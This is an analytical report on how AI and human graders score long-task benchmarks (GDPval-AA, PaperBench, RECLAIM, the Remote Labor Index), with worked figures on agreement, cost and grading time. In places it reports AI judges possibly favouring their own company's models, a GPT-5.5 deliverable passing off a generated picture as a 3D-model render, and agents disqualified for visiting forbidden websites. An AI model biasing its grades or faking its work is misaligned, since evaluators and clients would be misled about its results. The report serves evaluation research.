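With p at 80% and η at 90%, for instance, the judge picks A 74% of the time. The method infers the models' ratings from the judges' picks. But Artificial Analysis estimates reliability from earlier GDPval-AA verdicts, which also came from AI judges. If the current and earlier judges all favored longer reports, the method would rate models higher for length as if it were quality.

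A panel reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. If each judge handles a third of a model's matches, a judge that favours its own company's models by 6 percentage points raises their average result by 2 points. Models from companies without a judge on the panel don't get this boost. This could matter at the top of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, where only 10 Elo points separate Claude Opus 5.5 in first place from Kimi K3.1 Pro in third. By the Elo formula, a gap of that size gives an expected score of 51.4% to 48.6% between the two. The margins of error, at 26 or 27 Elo points, already make the order uncertain.

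Artificial Analysis tested its original Gemini judge extensively for self-preference and found none, according to a summary of a podcast with its founders, *Artificial Analysis: The Independent Ratings Agency of AI*. This is weak evidence, and it doesn't cover the current panel. The firm also reports finding minimal bias towards the judges' own model families in its version of a legal benchmark. However, the panel for that benchmark has different members and marks work against a rubric, which leaves less room for taste than choosing the better of two deliverables.

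Artificial Analysis's description of GDPval-AA doesn't report how often its grader agrees with experts. In August 2026, the company chose a new grader for three other benchmarks partly for its strong agreement with human judgment, but those benchmarks have official answers, which makes grading much easier. Good results on them are weak evidence that an AI can grade open-ended work. The Remote Labor Index tried an AI grader on freelance projects without success.

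The cost of judging is also unknown, because the leaderboard's cost per task covers the tokens used by the tested model but not those used by the judges. The panel almost certainly costs far less than experts would, and part of the saving could pay for the missing check of the panel against experts. About 300 expert comparisons, or 300 hours at an hour each, would measure how often the panel agrees with experts to within roughly five percentage points.

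## PaperBench: grading attempts to replicate research papers

In PaperBench, which Starace and colleagues at OpenAI released in April 2025, the work to be graded is a repository of research code and the results it produces. Grading takes so long that human experts marked attempts at only five papers, and the benchmark's main results come from an AI grader.

### Rebuilding a paper from scratch

In PaperBench, an AI agent receives a machine-learning paper and clarifications from its authors, and has to reproduce the paper's experiments by writing all the code itself. The agent can search the web but may not consult the authors' code, and it never sees the rubric. The benchmark uses 20 papers that were oral or spotlight presentations at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning.

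The repository must include a script that runs every experiment to regenerate the results. Before grading, Starace and colleagues copy the repository to a fresh machine and run the script there, so that the grader can tell computed results from numbers the agent typed into a file. They allowed each script 12 hours, but the average run took 5.5 minutes. Few research experiments run that fast, so most attempts probably repeated only a small part of the original work.

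A simple program also searched the agents' logs for forbidden websites, and people reviewed the matches. They disqualified 10 of the 646 runs.

### The rubric tree

Each rubric starts from a single statement, that the core contributions of the paper have been reproduced, and divides it into smaller and smaller requirements. The smallest ones, the pass-or-fail criteria, come in three types:

- Code development: does the source code contain a correct implementation of some part of the method?
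- Execution: did the script actually run a particular experiment?
- Result match: does the outcome agree with a particular finding in the paper?

Of the 8,316 criteria, 3,674 concern code, 4,076 concern execution and 566 concern results. The result criteria alone would be enough to define a replication, but almost every agent would score close to zero on them. Starace and colleagues added the other two types to give credit for partial progress.

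Suppose an invented rubric has three branches: code with weight 2, execution with weight 1 and results with weight 1. The code branch contains two criteria with weights 3 and 1, and the agent passes only the heavier one, so the branch scores 0.75. The execution branch has four equal criteria, of which the agent passes two, for a score of 0.5. The results branch has one criterion, which the agent fails. The attempt scores

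(2 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.5, or 50%.

The agent therefore gets half the marks without replicating any result. In this example, a wrong verdict on the result criterion would change the score by 25 points, compared with about 6 for a wrong verdict on one execution criterion.

Starace and colleagues kept dividing requirements until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The average rubric has 416 criteria, so by that estimate grading one attempt would take at most 416 × 15 minutes, or about 104 hours. Rubric length varies widely, and few papers are close to the average. The median rubric has about 192 criteria (at most 48 hours), the shortest has 69 (17 hours), and the longest has 1,963 (491 hours). The longest is for a paper on neural networks that solve physics equations, and it contains almost a quarter of all the criteria.

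### How long a human grader needs

Actual grading took much less time than the ceiling. Starace and colleagues report that it took "tens of hours" in preliminary experiments. Their cost chart assumes a lower figure of 12 hours, or $1,200 per attempt at $100 an hour.

A grader who takes 12 hours spends an average of 104 seconds on each of 416 criteria. That is possible if the grader can judge many criteria together. For example, when an attempt has no working script, the criteria for execution and results take little thought to grade, and if the script is missing altogether, the rules give zero on all of them. Long rubrics probably also repeat similar requirements for many versions of an experiment, so a grader who has found the relevant code once can check a whole group quickly. A nearly complete replication would allow fewer shortcuts, so the hours per attempt may rise as agents improve.

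The best available figure for production time comes from a human baseline. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had, or were studying for, a PhD in machine learning. They collected three independent attempts at each of four papers. After one week, only the best attempt at each paper continued, within a limit of four weeks of part-time work. On the three papers where work reached 48 tracked hours, the best attempts averaged 41.4% at that point. OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6% on the same papers.

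Dividing 12 hours by 48 gives PaperBench a grading ratio of 25%, close to GDPval's 27%. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because neither the 12-hour nor the 48-hour figure measures what the ratio is supposed to compare.

If grading took 20 hours instead of the assumed 12, the ratio would rise to 42%, and if it took 30, to 63%.

The best human attempts were also unfinished after 48 hours. They scored 72.4% on code, 20.4% on execution and 8.9% on results, so most of the experiments still had to be run and their results matched to the paper's. If the score rose in proportion to time, a full replication would take about 116 hours, and the ratio of grading time to replication time would fall to 10%. The remaining work may well be harder than average, which would lower the ratio further, but a finished replication would probably also take longer to grade.

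The timesheets also included hours when a participant's computer ran experiments unattended, even overnight, so the person's own working time was shorter than 48 hours. Participants could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, which may have made them faster than unaided experts. The baseline covers only three papers, and the 12-hour assumption is the same for every paper even though the longest rubric is 28 times the length of the shortest. The 25% figure is good enough to show that grading takes a substantial fraction of production time, but it is too imprecise for a comparison with GDPval to within a few percentage points.

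### The cost of writing the rubrics

Writing a rubric took longer than using it once. Each one took many tens of hours of work, spread over several weeks. Two research engineers drafted it, colleagues reviewed it over several rounds, and one of the paper's original authors then corrected it under a formal agreement. Starace and colleagues approached 42 authors to find 20 who would take part. They also had trouble training others to write rubrics to their standard, so hiring more writers would not have been an easy way to expand the benchmark.

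If "many tens of hours" means about 50, writing the 20 rubrics took roughly 1,000 hours, or about an hour and a half for each of the 646 runs. That is less time than human grading would have taken.

### Why people did not grade every run

Grading 646 runs at 12 hours each would take about 7,750 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work for one person, and would cost about $775,000 at $100 an hour. At 20 hours each, grading would take about 12,900 hours.

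Grading a single model by hand would be more manageable. The main experiment gave each model three attempts at each of 20 papers, and grading those 60 attempts would take 720 hours and cost $72,000. OpenAI's experts probably spent more time than that on each model in GDPval. PaperBench is hard to grade by hand partly because Starace and colleagues ran many experiments, including tests of different instructions and time limits. It is also hard because each grader has to know enough machine learning to follow a research paper and find errors in unfamiliar code.

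A 12-hour attempt by o1 cost about $400 in model fees. Human grading would have cost three times as much, so most of an evaluation's budget would have gone to graders.

### How the AI grader works

Starace and colleagues call their AI grader SimpleJudge. It grades one criterion at a time and starts by selecting files. For a criterion about code or execution, it considers the source code, documentation and settings. For a criterion about results, it considers documentation and the data files that the script created or changed.

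SimpleJudge loads all of these files if they fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Otherwise, the model gets a list of the file names and ranks them by relevance to the criterion. SimpleJudge then loads the ten most relevant files, or as many as fit.

The model also receives the paper, the authors' clarifications and some neighbouring criteria for context. It first describes what a correct solution should look like, then compares the files with that description and gives a mark of 0 or 1, with reasons. A second model, GPT-4o, extracts the mark from this answer. The process repeats for every criterion, and the weighted averages of the marks give the overall score.

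With OpenAI's o3-mini as the grading model, SimpleJudge costs about $66 per attempt (an average of about 16 cents per criterion), an eighteenth of the assumed human cost. It processes about 50 million tokens (pieces of words) of input per attempt, or roughly 120,000 per criterion, because it rereads the paper and the code for each criterion, while a human grader reads the paper once. SimpleJudge is cheaper only because the price per token is so low.

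The design has some obvious weaknesses. An implementation may span more than the ten files the model receives, and its instructions require it to treat anything missing as a failure. SimpleJudge also selects only plain-text data files for the result criteria, so it would probably miss a finding that appears only in an image of a graph. It never runs the code itself, although the script's log provides some evidence of what happened.

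### Checking the grader against human marks

Starace and colleagues built a separate dataset, JudgeEval, to test SimpleJudge. It contains partial replications of four PaperBench papers and one additional paper, some written from scratch and others modified from the original authors' code. Experts marked the replications against the full rubrics, and the test measures how well an AI grader's marks match the experts'.

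The main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision P is the share of the AI grader's passes that the human also passed. Recall R is the share of the human's passes that the AI grader also passed. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose a human marks 40 of 100 criteria as passed, the AI grader marks 45, and 35 criteria are on both lists. Precision is 35/45, or 0.78, and recall is 35/40, or 0.88. The F1 score is 0.82. A perfect match would score 1, and a grader that marked at random scored 0.49 in JudgeEval. Starace and colleagues averaged the results across papers.

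| Grading model | Overall F1 | Code | Execution | Results | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |

PaperBench chose o3-mini as its grader because o1 costs more than 12 times as much and scores only 0.01 higher. Both models did worst on code, where the grader has to decide whether an implementation is correct just by reading it. This is much harder than comparing a number in a results file with one in the paper.

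o3-mini's accuracy was also 0.83, so it disagreed with the human on about one criterion in six, or about 70 criteria on an average rubric. Wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancel out in the overall score, but not when an attempt truly passes or fails nearly every criterion. With a recall of 0.83, a perfect replication would score around 83%. If SimpleJudge also wrongly passed 17% of failed criteria on very weak attempts, no agent could have averaged much below 17%, yet o3-mini averaged 2.6% as an agent. SimpleJudge must therefore be far more accurate on weak attempts than it was in JudgeEval, presumably because missing code is easy to recognise.

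The best agent in the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged only 21.0%, so wrongly failed criteria had little effect on the early-2025 scores. Much stronger agents now exist, and their attempts will contain more plausible but subtly wrong code, which is hard to grade. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that SimpleJudge is less accurate than an expert, can give the same work different marks, and needs testing on repositories designed to fool it.

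### How good are the human marks?

JudgeEval treats the expert's mark as correct whenever the two graders disagree, and the cost chart gives human graders a perfect score. Evidence from other benchmarks suggests that this assumption overstates how accurate human graders are.

For *Idea2Plan* (2025), a test of how well models plan research, two people independently answered the same yes-or-no rubric questions about 30 research plans. They agreed on 88.4% of the questions, and a third person settled the rest. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers professional reasoning, the F1 score between two experts was 0.813. The AI graders GPT-4.1 and o4-mini scored 0.802 and 0.801 against the same experts. An F1 score of 0.83 might therefore be about as high as two people would reach with each other, although people could be more or less consistent when checking research code.

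A rough calculation shows how much the assumption could matter. Suppose PaperBench's experts were as consistent as the people in *Idea2Plan*, and every grader's mistakes were independent. By the calculation used for GDPval's experts, 88.4% agreement means that each person is right about 94% of the time. The AI grader's true accuracy a then satisfies

0.94a + 0.06(1 − a) = 0.83,

which gives a ≈ 0.88. SimpleJudge would be right on 88% of criteria instead of 83%. The correction could go the other way if people and models tend to make the same mistakes, for instance by accepting code that looks right but contains a hidden error. In that case they would agree on wrong marks, and 83% would overstate the grader's accuracy.

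A second expert's marks on the same five papers would help settle the question. This would take only about 60 hours, at 12 hours per paper with one attempt each. *Idea2Plan* used this kind of check and found an F1 score of 0.937 for GPT-5, a newer model than any in JudgeEval. Every AI grader it tested was too lenient, making more wrong passes than wrong failures. o3-mini shows no such bias in JudgeEval, where its precision and recall are equal.

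### Cheaper versions

PaperBench Code-Dev is a reduced version of the benchmark that skips the execution and result criteria. Nobody has to run the agent's script, so no expensive graphics processor is needed. Grading costs about 85% less, falling from $66 to $10 per attempt. The number of criteria falls by only 56%, so each verdict must also cost less, probably because the grader has less to read.

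o1 averaged 43.4% on Code-Dev, but Code-Dev scores correlate only weakly with full PaperBench scores (0.48 for o1, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). SimpleJudge is also less accurate on code than on any other type of criterion. A high Code-Dev score therefore means that an AI grader judged the code to be good, which is much weaker evidence than a reproduced result. Starace and colleagues recommend Code-Dev as a noisy preliminary indication.

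Some researchers still use Code-Dev as their main test. *What Makes AI Research Replicable* (2025), which proposes a way of organising knowledge from papers for AI agents, used a small subset of it with o3-mini as the grader. The paper explains that the full evaluation was expensive and slow. It also limited the agents to one hour per paper to save more time and money.

Starace and colleagues also tried shorter rubrics that still covered all three types of criteria. Below a chosen level of the tree, they merged all the criteria in a branch into one, and the grader gave the whole branch a mark between 0 and 1. Keeping three levels cut the cost about tenfold, which would bring $66 down to roughly $7. On the one attempt they describe, the score stayed close to that from the full rubric. They call the results preliminary and report that the method worked badly in other cases.

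Merging criteria makes each verdict harder, because the grader has to weigh several requirements at once, as in a holistic verdict. Starace and colleagues expect merging to become more practical as models improve. A reliable grader could also work from less detailed rubrics, which could save much of the work of writing them. It is unknown whether human graders would save as much time with a merged rubric, since they would make fewer separate decisions but would still have to find and read the same code.

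### Newer graders for research replication

PaperBench's tasks and scoring method remain in use. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) included three PaperBench papers in a study of whether agents can work for a requested length of time, and kept the benchmark's type of score. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's toolkit, has an unfinished version of PaperBench. Its documentation advises users to keep the same grading model when they compare agents. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also discourages people from replacing o3-mini, now an old model, with a better one, because they would have to regrade earlier attempts before comparing scores.

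*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) replaces PaperBench's long list of criteria with one main result per paper. It covers 100 papers from a 2025 conference, and agents may use any code and data the original authors released. An AI grader, Claude Sonnet 5, examines the logs and saved files and gives a score from 0 to 10, where 8 or more means the agent reproduced the result. Unlike SimpleJudge, it can write and run its own programs to recalculate results. It treats the agent's report as unproven, and a serious violation, such as copying a number from the paper, reduces the score to zero.

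The human check was also much larger than JudgeEval. Three people graded all 396 runs that started, with one grader per run, without seeing the AI grader's scores. At 12 hours per run, the grading would have taken about 4,750 hours, or most of a working year for each person, so they presumably worked much faster. Judging one result from one experiment is a smaller task than marking 416 criteria, even if the graders had to read many of the same files.

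Salunkhe and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.82 between the AI grader and the humans and compare it with PaperBench's 0.83. But PaperBench's score is for grading individual criteria, while RECLAIM's is for judging whether a whole run reproduced the result. The AI grader also counted only 73 of 400 runs as successful, and F1 leaves out runs that both graders fail. If the humans also counted about 73 successes, an F1 of 0.82 means that the graders agreed on about 60 of them and disagreed on about 26 runs in total. They would then agree on roughly 93% of all runs, compared with 83% of criteria for SimpleJudge. However, only one person graded each run, so the check doesn't measure how often two people would agree.

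*SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) keeps a list of separate requirements but replaces pass or fail with five levels, from 0 for absent or contradictory code to 1 for a faithful implementation. The grader, GPT-5.5, only reads the code, as in Code-Dev. The 30 papers have 1,491 requirements in total, about 50 each. AI agents drafted the requirements and human reviewers corrected them, rejecting about 17% of the drafts. People also checked a random sample of 200 of the grader's verdicts and agreed with about 87%. Sampling saves expert time, since even at 15 minutes per verdict this check would take no more than 50 hours. But the reviewers verified existing scores instead of marking the code independently, which may have inclined them to agree. Most disagreements were about whether a core method was incomplete or missing, a distinction that pass-or-fail marking doesn't require.

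*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) is PaperBench's closest successor in method and covers other sciences. Its 93 tasks come from fields including chemistry, biology and robotics. Each task concerns one central claim from a paper, and the rubrics have a median of 38 criteria. Building and checking the tasks took more than 1,000 hours of doctoral-level work, or about ten hours per task, compared with many tens of hours for each PaperBench rubric. The narrower scope probably explains much of the difference.

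Wu and colleagues also divide the grading between ordinary programs and an AI model. The programs check whatever has a definite answer, such as units, file formats and whether a number lies within an allowed range, while GPT-5.6 Sol judges the requirements that need scientific interpretation. This limits the AI grader's influence, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the ten agents, so it could still favor its own work. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, came first with an average score of 59.1%, less than a point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, so a slight preference for OpenAI's work could have decided their order.

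An AI grader can also use an existing replication by human experts as a reference. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which covers social and behavioural science, compares the agent's interpretation of a study with the report of people who had already replicated it. This limits the benchmark to studies that someone has already spent the time to replicate.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) instead gives its AI grader more freedom to investigate. The grader has the same tools and computing resources as the agent, a full record of the agent's work, and the original figure the agent had to reproduce. It judges five broad qualities: the visual match, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness of the experiment, use of the computing budget, and scientific integrity. A close match to the figure isn't enough to succeed, because an agent could produce one with a poor experiment. Grading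 this way is closer to how a human expert would review a replication than giving 416 separate marks, but it leaves more to the grader's discretion.

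## The Remote Labor Index: short human verdicts on long freelance projects

Graders in the Remote Labor Index give each project a single verdict, whereas a PaperBench grader gives hundreds of separate marks to one piece of work. A verdict takes 11.4 minutes on average, for a project that took a freelancer an average of 28.9 hours. The grading ratio is under 1%, compared with about 27% in GDPval. Graders could work this fast partly because almost everything the AI systems delivered in 2025 was unacceptable, often obviously so.

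### The projects

The index is a joint project of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Mazeika and colleagues took most of the index's 240 projects from Upwork, an online marketplace where clients hire freelancers. They recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the site, and bought samples of their past work. Fewer than half of the 550 projects the freelancers supplied passed the checks. The team added a few dozen from elsewhere, mostly digital work that its makers had posted online.

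Each project has a client's brief, any files needed for the work, and the professional's deliverable. Much of the set is visual or audio work, such as animation, 3D modelling, architecture and music. One client wanted two Halloween-themed Facebook ads, and another wanted five animations of a new pair of earbuds, along with the 3D models.

The median production time is 11.5 hours, but the mean is 28.9 because a few projects took much longer, up to 450 hours. These self-reported times are available for 84% of the projects.

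The selection of projects also affects how long grading takes. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that nobody can judge immediately, such as search-engine optimisation, where a client has to wait for results. They also left out deliverables that graders couldn't open in a web browser, which excluded most desktop and back-end software. The remaining projects can still take a long time to judge.

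### One question instead of a checklist

A grader starts with the brief and the human deliverable, then opens the AI's files on a purpose-built website that displays dozens of formats, including architectural drawings and playable web games. The grader chooses one of three verdicts:

1. A reasonable client would not accept the AI's work, because it meets the brief less well than the human's or is of much lower quality.
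2. A reasonable client would accept it, and it meets the brief as well as the human's.
3. The same as 2, and the AI's work is better overall.

The second and third verdicts count as a pass. The AI system's automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Graders also write a short justification.

The training materials described a "zone of acceptable error" around the human deliverable. If the freelancer left out a minor component and the client still accepted the work, graders were supposed to forgive the same omission by the AI. For fewer than 20 projects, the website also shows notes on details such as an extra feature in the human version that the brief doesn't mention.

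Mazeika and colleagues dropped rubrics because work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. This also saved time, because graders were told to stop and fail a project as soon as they found a fatal flaw. With a rubric, they would normally have had to mark the remaining items as well.

A single verdict gives no credit for partial progress. An AI system that delivers nothing and one that narrowly misses the professional standard both fail. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had graders compare two AI systems' deliverables for the same project, with the human version as a guide. Graders said which was closer to acceptable and which was of higher quality, but quality decided the comparison only when both deliverables were acceptable. These comparisons produce Elo scores, with human professionals fixed at 1,000. The best agent in 2025, Manus, scored 509.

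### How long the graders took

Graders took an average of 11.4 of the 20 minutes allowed to reach a pass-or-fail verdict, and 17.4 of the 30 minutes allowed to compare two AI systems. The limits were soft, and a few gradings ran over.

| Grading | Time (minutes) | Share of mean production time | Share of median production time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass-or-fail verdict | 11.4 | 0.66% | 1.7% |
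| One verdict at the requested maximum | 20 | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| Three pass-or-fail verdicts | 34.2 | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| One comparison of two AI systems | 17.4 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

The 0.66% figure is the total time for one verdict on every project divided by the total production time. Ratios for individual projects must vary widely, since the same 20-minute limit applied to short and long projects. An 11.4-minute verdict would equal nearly 10% of the production time for a two-hour project but only 0.04% for the 450-hour project.

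A majority of three graders decides each result. Grading one AI system therefore takes 240 projects × 3 graders × 11.4 minutes, or about 137 hours. The paper's appendix mentions "2 to 3 evaluations" per project, which suggests that a third grader sometimes voted only when the first two disagreed. If that was the usual practice, the total would be about 94 hours. Both figures are far below the roughly 2,000 hours of expert time that went into each model's original GDPval score.

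Ranking the systems took more work. Mazeika and colleagues compared each pair of systems on a median of 25 projects. Their Elo table has seven entries, including two versions of GPT-5 with different tools, so there were 21 pairs. If the mean was also 25, graders compared about 525 pairs of deliverables. That would take about 305 hours with two graders per comparison and 457 with three.

Even these short verdicts probably cost more than the AI's work. Generating an AI deliverable cost $2.34 on average. Dividing the freelancers' average price by their average production time gives a rate of about $22 an hour. If graders earned the same, three verdicts would cost about $12.50, more than five times as much as the deliverable.

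Some of the graders were also not specialists in the work they judged. Mazeika and colleagues describe them as "trained workers and subject experts", whereas every GDPval grader worked in the occupation concerned. The 11.4 minutes therefore includes time spent by trained reviewers who may never have designed a floor plan, and an architect might have worked faster or noticed more.

Because this ratio is so low, trying an AI system before hiring a freelancer could save time even if the system almost always fails. By GDPval's break-even rule, and ignoring the time the system takes to run, one 11.4-minute review saves time on average if more than 0.66% of the deliverables are acceptable. Manus reached 2.5% in 2025, but the projects it completed were cheap, worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. If working hours were proportional to price, trying Manus first would have saved about 21 minutes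 of human work per project and required 11 minutes of review. With three reviewers, the review would have taken longer than the work it saved.

### Why the verdicts were so quick

Across the six agents in the main results, about 25 of 1,440 deliverables passed. Mazeika and colleagues analysed the written justifications from roughly 400 gradings. They found corrupt, empty or unusable files in 17.6% of the deliverables, missing or truncated parts in 35.7% (one video lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes), poor quality in 45.6% and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. A deliverable could have several of these problems.

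Corrupt and missing files affected at most 53.3% of deliverables, so graders must have rejected most of the rest for other reasons. But many of the quality problems were also easy to see. Some drawings were childlike, made of basic geometric shapes, and one house changed its appearance from one 3D view to the next.

A grader can reject an empty file in seconds. Graders probably spent much of the 11.4 minutes reading the brief and looking at the human version, which took the same time whatever the AI had produced.

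Accepting a deliverable should take much longer, because the grader has to check that nothing important is wrong. One project, an apartment redesign, requires three bathroom designs with at least three rendered views each, three materials boards, six furniture layouts, four technical plans and a clean tracing of an old floor plan. That makes at least 23 images and drawings, not counting the 3D models, and the human deliverable contains a similar number. A grader who looked at all of them, roughly 46, in 20 minutes would have about 26 seconds for each and no time to read the brief or measure anything.

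The average time says almost nothing about how long such an inspection takes. If a share p of deliverables passes, the average grading time is

T = pA + (1 − p)R,

where A is the average time for a pass and R is the average time for a rejection. With p at 1.7%, A could be an hour and R 10.5 minutes, and T would still be 11.4 minutes. The published average is thus mainly a measure of how long it takes to reject bad work.

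Mazeika and colleagues recognised this problem. They wrote that the early deliverables often had glaring errors, and they expected grading to take longer and graders to agree less often as AI systems came closer to completing the projects. They suggested more experienced graders and longer grading times as a remedy.

### Agreement when almost everything fails

The reported agreement rate for pass-or-fail verdicts was 94.4%. This looks much better than the 71% between GDPval's experts, but chance agreement is also much higher when nearly everything fails. If two graders each passed 2.5% of deliverables completely at random, they would agree with probability

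0.975² + 0.025² = 0.951,

or 95.1% of the time. The comparison is inexact because 2.5% is Manus's final score and Mazeika and colleagues do not report how often individual graders voted to pass. At an individual pass rate of 5%, chance agreement would be 90.5%, and the graders would be doing noticeably better than chance.

Judging by the 94.4% agreement rate, a second grader would usually have rejected a deliverable that the first accepted. In 1,000 pairs of votes, that rate means 56 disagreements, each with exactly one vote to pass. Suppose both graders vote to pass in another 17 pairs, in line with the 1.7% of deliverables that passed overall. That makes 56 + 2 × 17 = 90 votes to pass, and the other grader agreed with only 34 of them, or 38%.

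This estimate could be wrong if the agreement rate came from an unusual subset of projects, or if many deliverables passed and then failed an audit. The audit covered every deliverable that graders accepted, which was possible because there were so few. It should have caught most undeserved passes, so the final scores are probably more reliable than the individual votes.

Mazeika and colleagues checked the rejections less thoroughly. Two of them graded one randomly chosen AI deliverable from each of 50 random projects and found no case in which graders had wrongly preferred the human version. With no errors in 50 checks, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8% (at 95% confidence), because

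(1 − 0.058)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05.

An error rate of 5.8% would be more than twice Manus's score of 2.5%. If graders had wrongly rejected 5.8% of the deliverables they failed, Manus's true automation rate would have been about 8%. Nothing suggests that they made so many mistakes, and they were unlikely to misjudge obviously broken work. But the check is too small to measure an automation rate near 2% precisely.

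Graders agreed less often when they compared two AI systems. They gave the same answer 56.9% of the time, chose opposite winners 5.9% of the time, and otherwise differed over whether to call a tie. GDPval's formula gives half credit when only one grader calls a tie, which would put their agreement at about 75%. That is close to GDPval's 71%, although frequent ties raise the index's figure. When a verdict isn't obvious, the index's graders seem to agree about as often as GDPval's experts.

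### An AI grader that accepted too much

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported an attempt to replace the human graders with an AI agent. The agent opened both deliverables in real applications, inspected them as a client would, and decided whether the AI's work was acceptable.

Humans had accepted 3.3% of the work produced by four older systems: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max. The researchers set a single threshold so that the AI grader would accept about the same share of that work, then applied that threshold to two newer models.

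| AI system | Accepted by humans | Accepted by the AI grader | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older systems | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 |

The match on the older systems is not evidence that the grader is accurate, because the researchers chose the threshold to produce that match. A grader can also accept the right number of projects without accepting the right ones.

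The percentages for GPT-5.5 mean that humans accepted 15 projects and the AI grader accepted 43. Even if those 43 include all 15 that humans accepted, the AI grader also accepted 28 of the 225 that humans rejected, or 12%. For Opus 4.8, it accepted at least 25 of the 220 that humans rejected, or 11%. For the older systems, it can't have wrongly accepted much more than 3%, because it accepted only about 3% of all projects. The newer models' failures were therefore at least three times as likely to be wrongly accepted.

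The Center for AI Safety attributes this to the AI grader's weakness at using professional software. To judge a building design properly, a grader has to open the 3D model, rotate it and compare it with the pictures. Current agents are bad at this, so an AI grader tends to miss the same faults that an AI worker misses in its own output.

In the main example, the apartment project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the redesigned bathroom that was supposed to be a view of its 3D model. But the picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model was a misshapen block without surface textures. The fake is obvious as soon as someone opens the 3D model, but a grader that looks only at the picture may well accept it.

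This explanation is plausible, but a change in how the agents worked may also have contributed. For the newer models, the researchers added a second agent that criticised each deliverable, and the first agent revised its work until the critic accepted it or the money ran out. The critic opened files, took screenshots and checked the work against the brief, much as the AI grader did. Many deliverables had therefore passed one AI review before the AI grader assessed them, so most of the faults that AI reviewers notice would be gone, and the remaining faults would be ones that AI reviewers tend to miss. Running the AI grader on work from the same models without the critic would show how much this mattered.

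The AI grader was better at ranking. Its order of the systems had a correlation of 0.90 with the human order, where 1 would mean identical orders. The correlation probably covers only the six systems named above. The four older ones differed by four accepted projects out of 240, so their order is largely due to chance. The correlation mostly reflects that the grader put the two new models above the four old ones. That is useful for tracking progress but wouldn't necessarily help someone choose between two similar models.

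For absolute scores, the Center for AI Safety kept the human graders, and it cites the results of GDPval's AI grader in support.

### The scores in 2026

The same announcement gave a human-graded score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, the highest at the time. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1%, based on the 218 projects evaluated before the US government restricted access to the model. The 15.8% score corresponds to 38 of the full 240 projects, so the team apparently evaluated the remaining 22 later.

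In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and roughly 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, singled out Fable 5.2's result as proof that the model can do tasks that were previously impossible.

The table shows how often two graders would agree by chance if each passed work at the rate of the published score.

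| AI system | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% | 6 | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | 52% |

The 94.4% agreement rate from 2025 doesn't show whether graders agree as often about Fable 5.2's work. If they did, it would be strong evidence that they judge reliably, because chance alone would produce only 52% agreement.

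The Center for AI Safety says Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, did the manual grading, but The Decoder says the graders were at the Center. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes the graders as trained experts. It is unclear who graded Fable 5.2. All but 10 of the projects are private, so Anthropic couldn't have produced the score from public material alone. Scale Labs evaluates models on request and may well have graded this one, but Anthropic could also have had access to the private projects and arranged the grading itself.

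The answer matters because an AI grader could have inflated the score. If an AI grader accepted all the good deliverables and wrongly accepted 12% of the bad ones, as with GPT-5.5, a reported 41.3% would mean a true rate of about 33%. If the grader instead multiplied the true rate by 2.3 to 2.9, as it did for the two models in July, the true rate would be 14% to 18%, about the same as Fable 5's. There is no sign that Anthropic used such a grader, and the index normally uses human graders.

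### Has grading become slower?

The July results did not include new grading times, so the averages of 11.4 and 17.4 minutes still cover only the 2025 deliverables. Grading has probably become slower since then. The Center for AI Safety wrote that the benchmark was becoming more expensive to score as models improved. Scale Labs says that the time and cost of manual grading make it hard to test new agents often.

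The critic that reviews each deliverable should also have removed many of the faults that let graders reject early work quickly. The agents now have up to 24 hours for each project and more than 30 professional applications. Their work can still fail on small details. Fable 5's redesign of an engagement ring was much better than earlier attempts, but on close inspection the prongs around the stone were crudely rounded. A grader needs more time to notice this than to reject a file that won't open.

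Longer projects may also add to grading time. The Center for AI Safety found that the newer models succeed about as often on long projects as on short ones, or slightly more often, so graders will have to inspect some very large deliverables in full instead of rejecting nearly all of them early.

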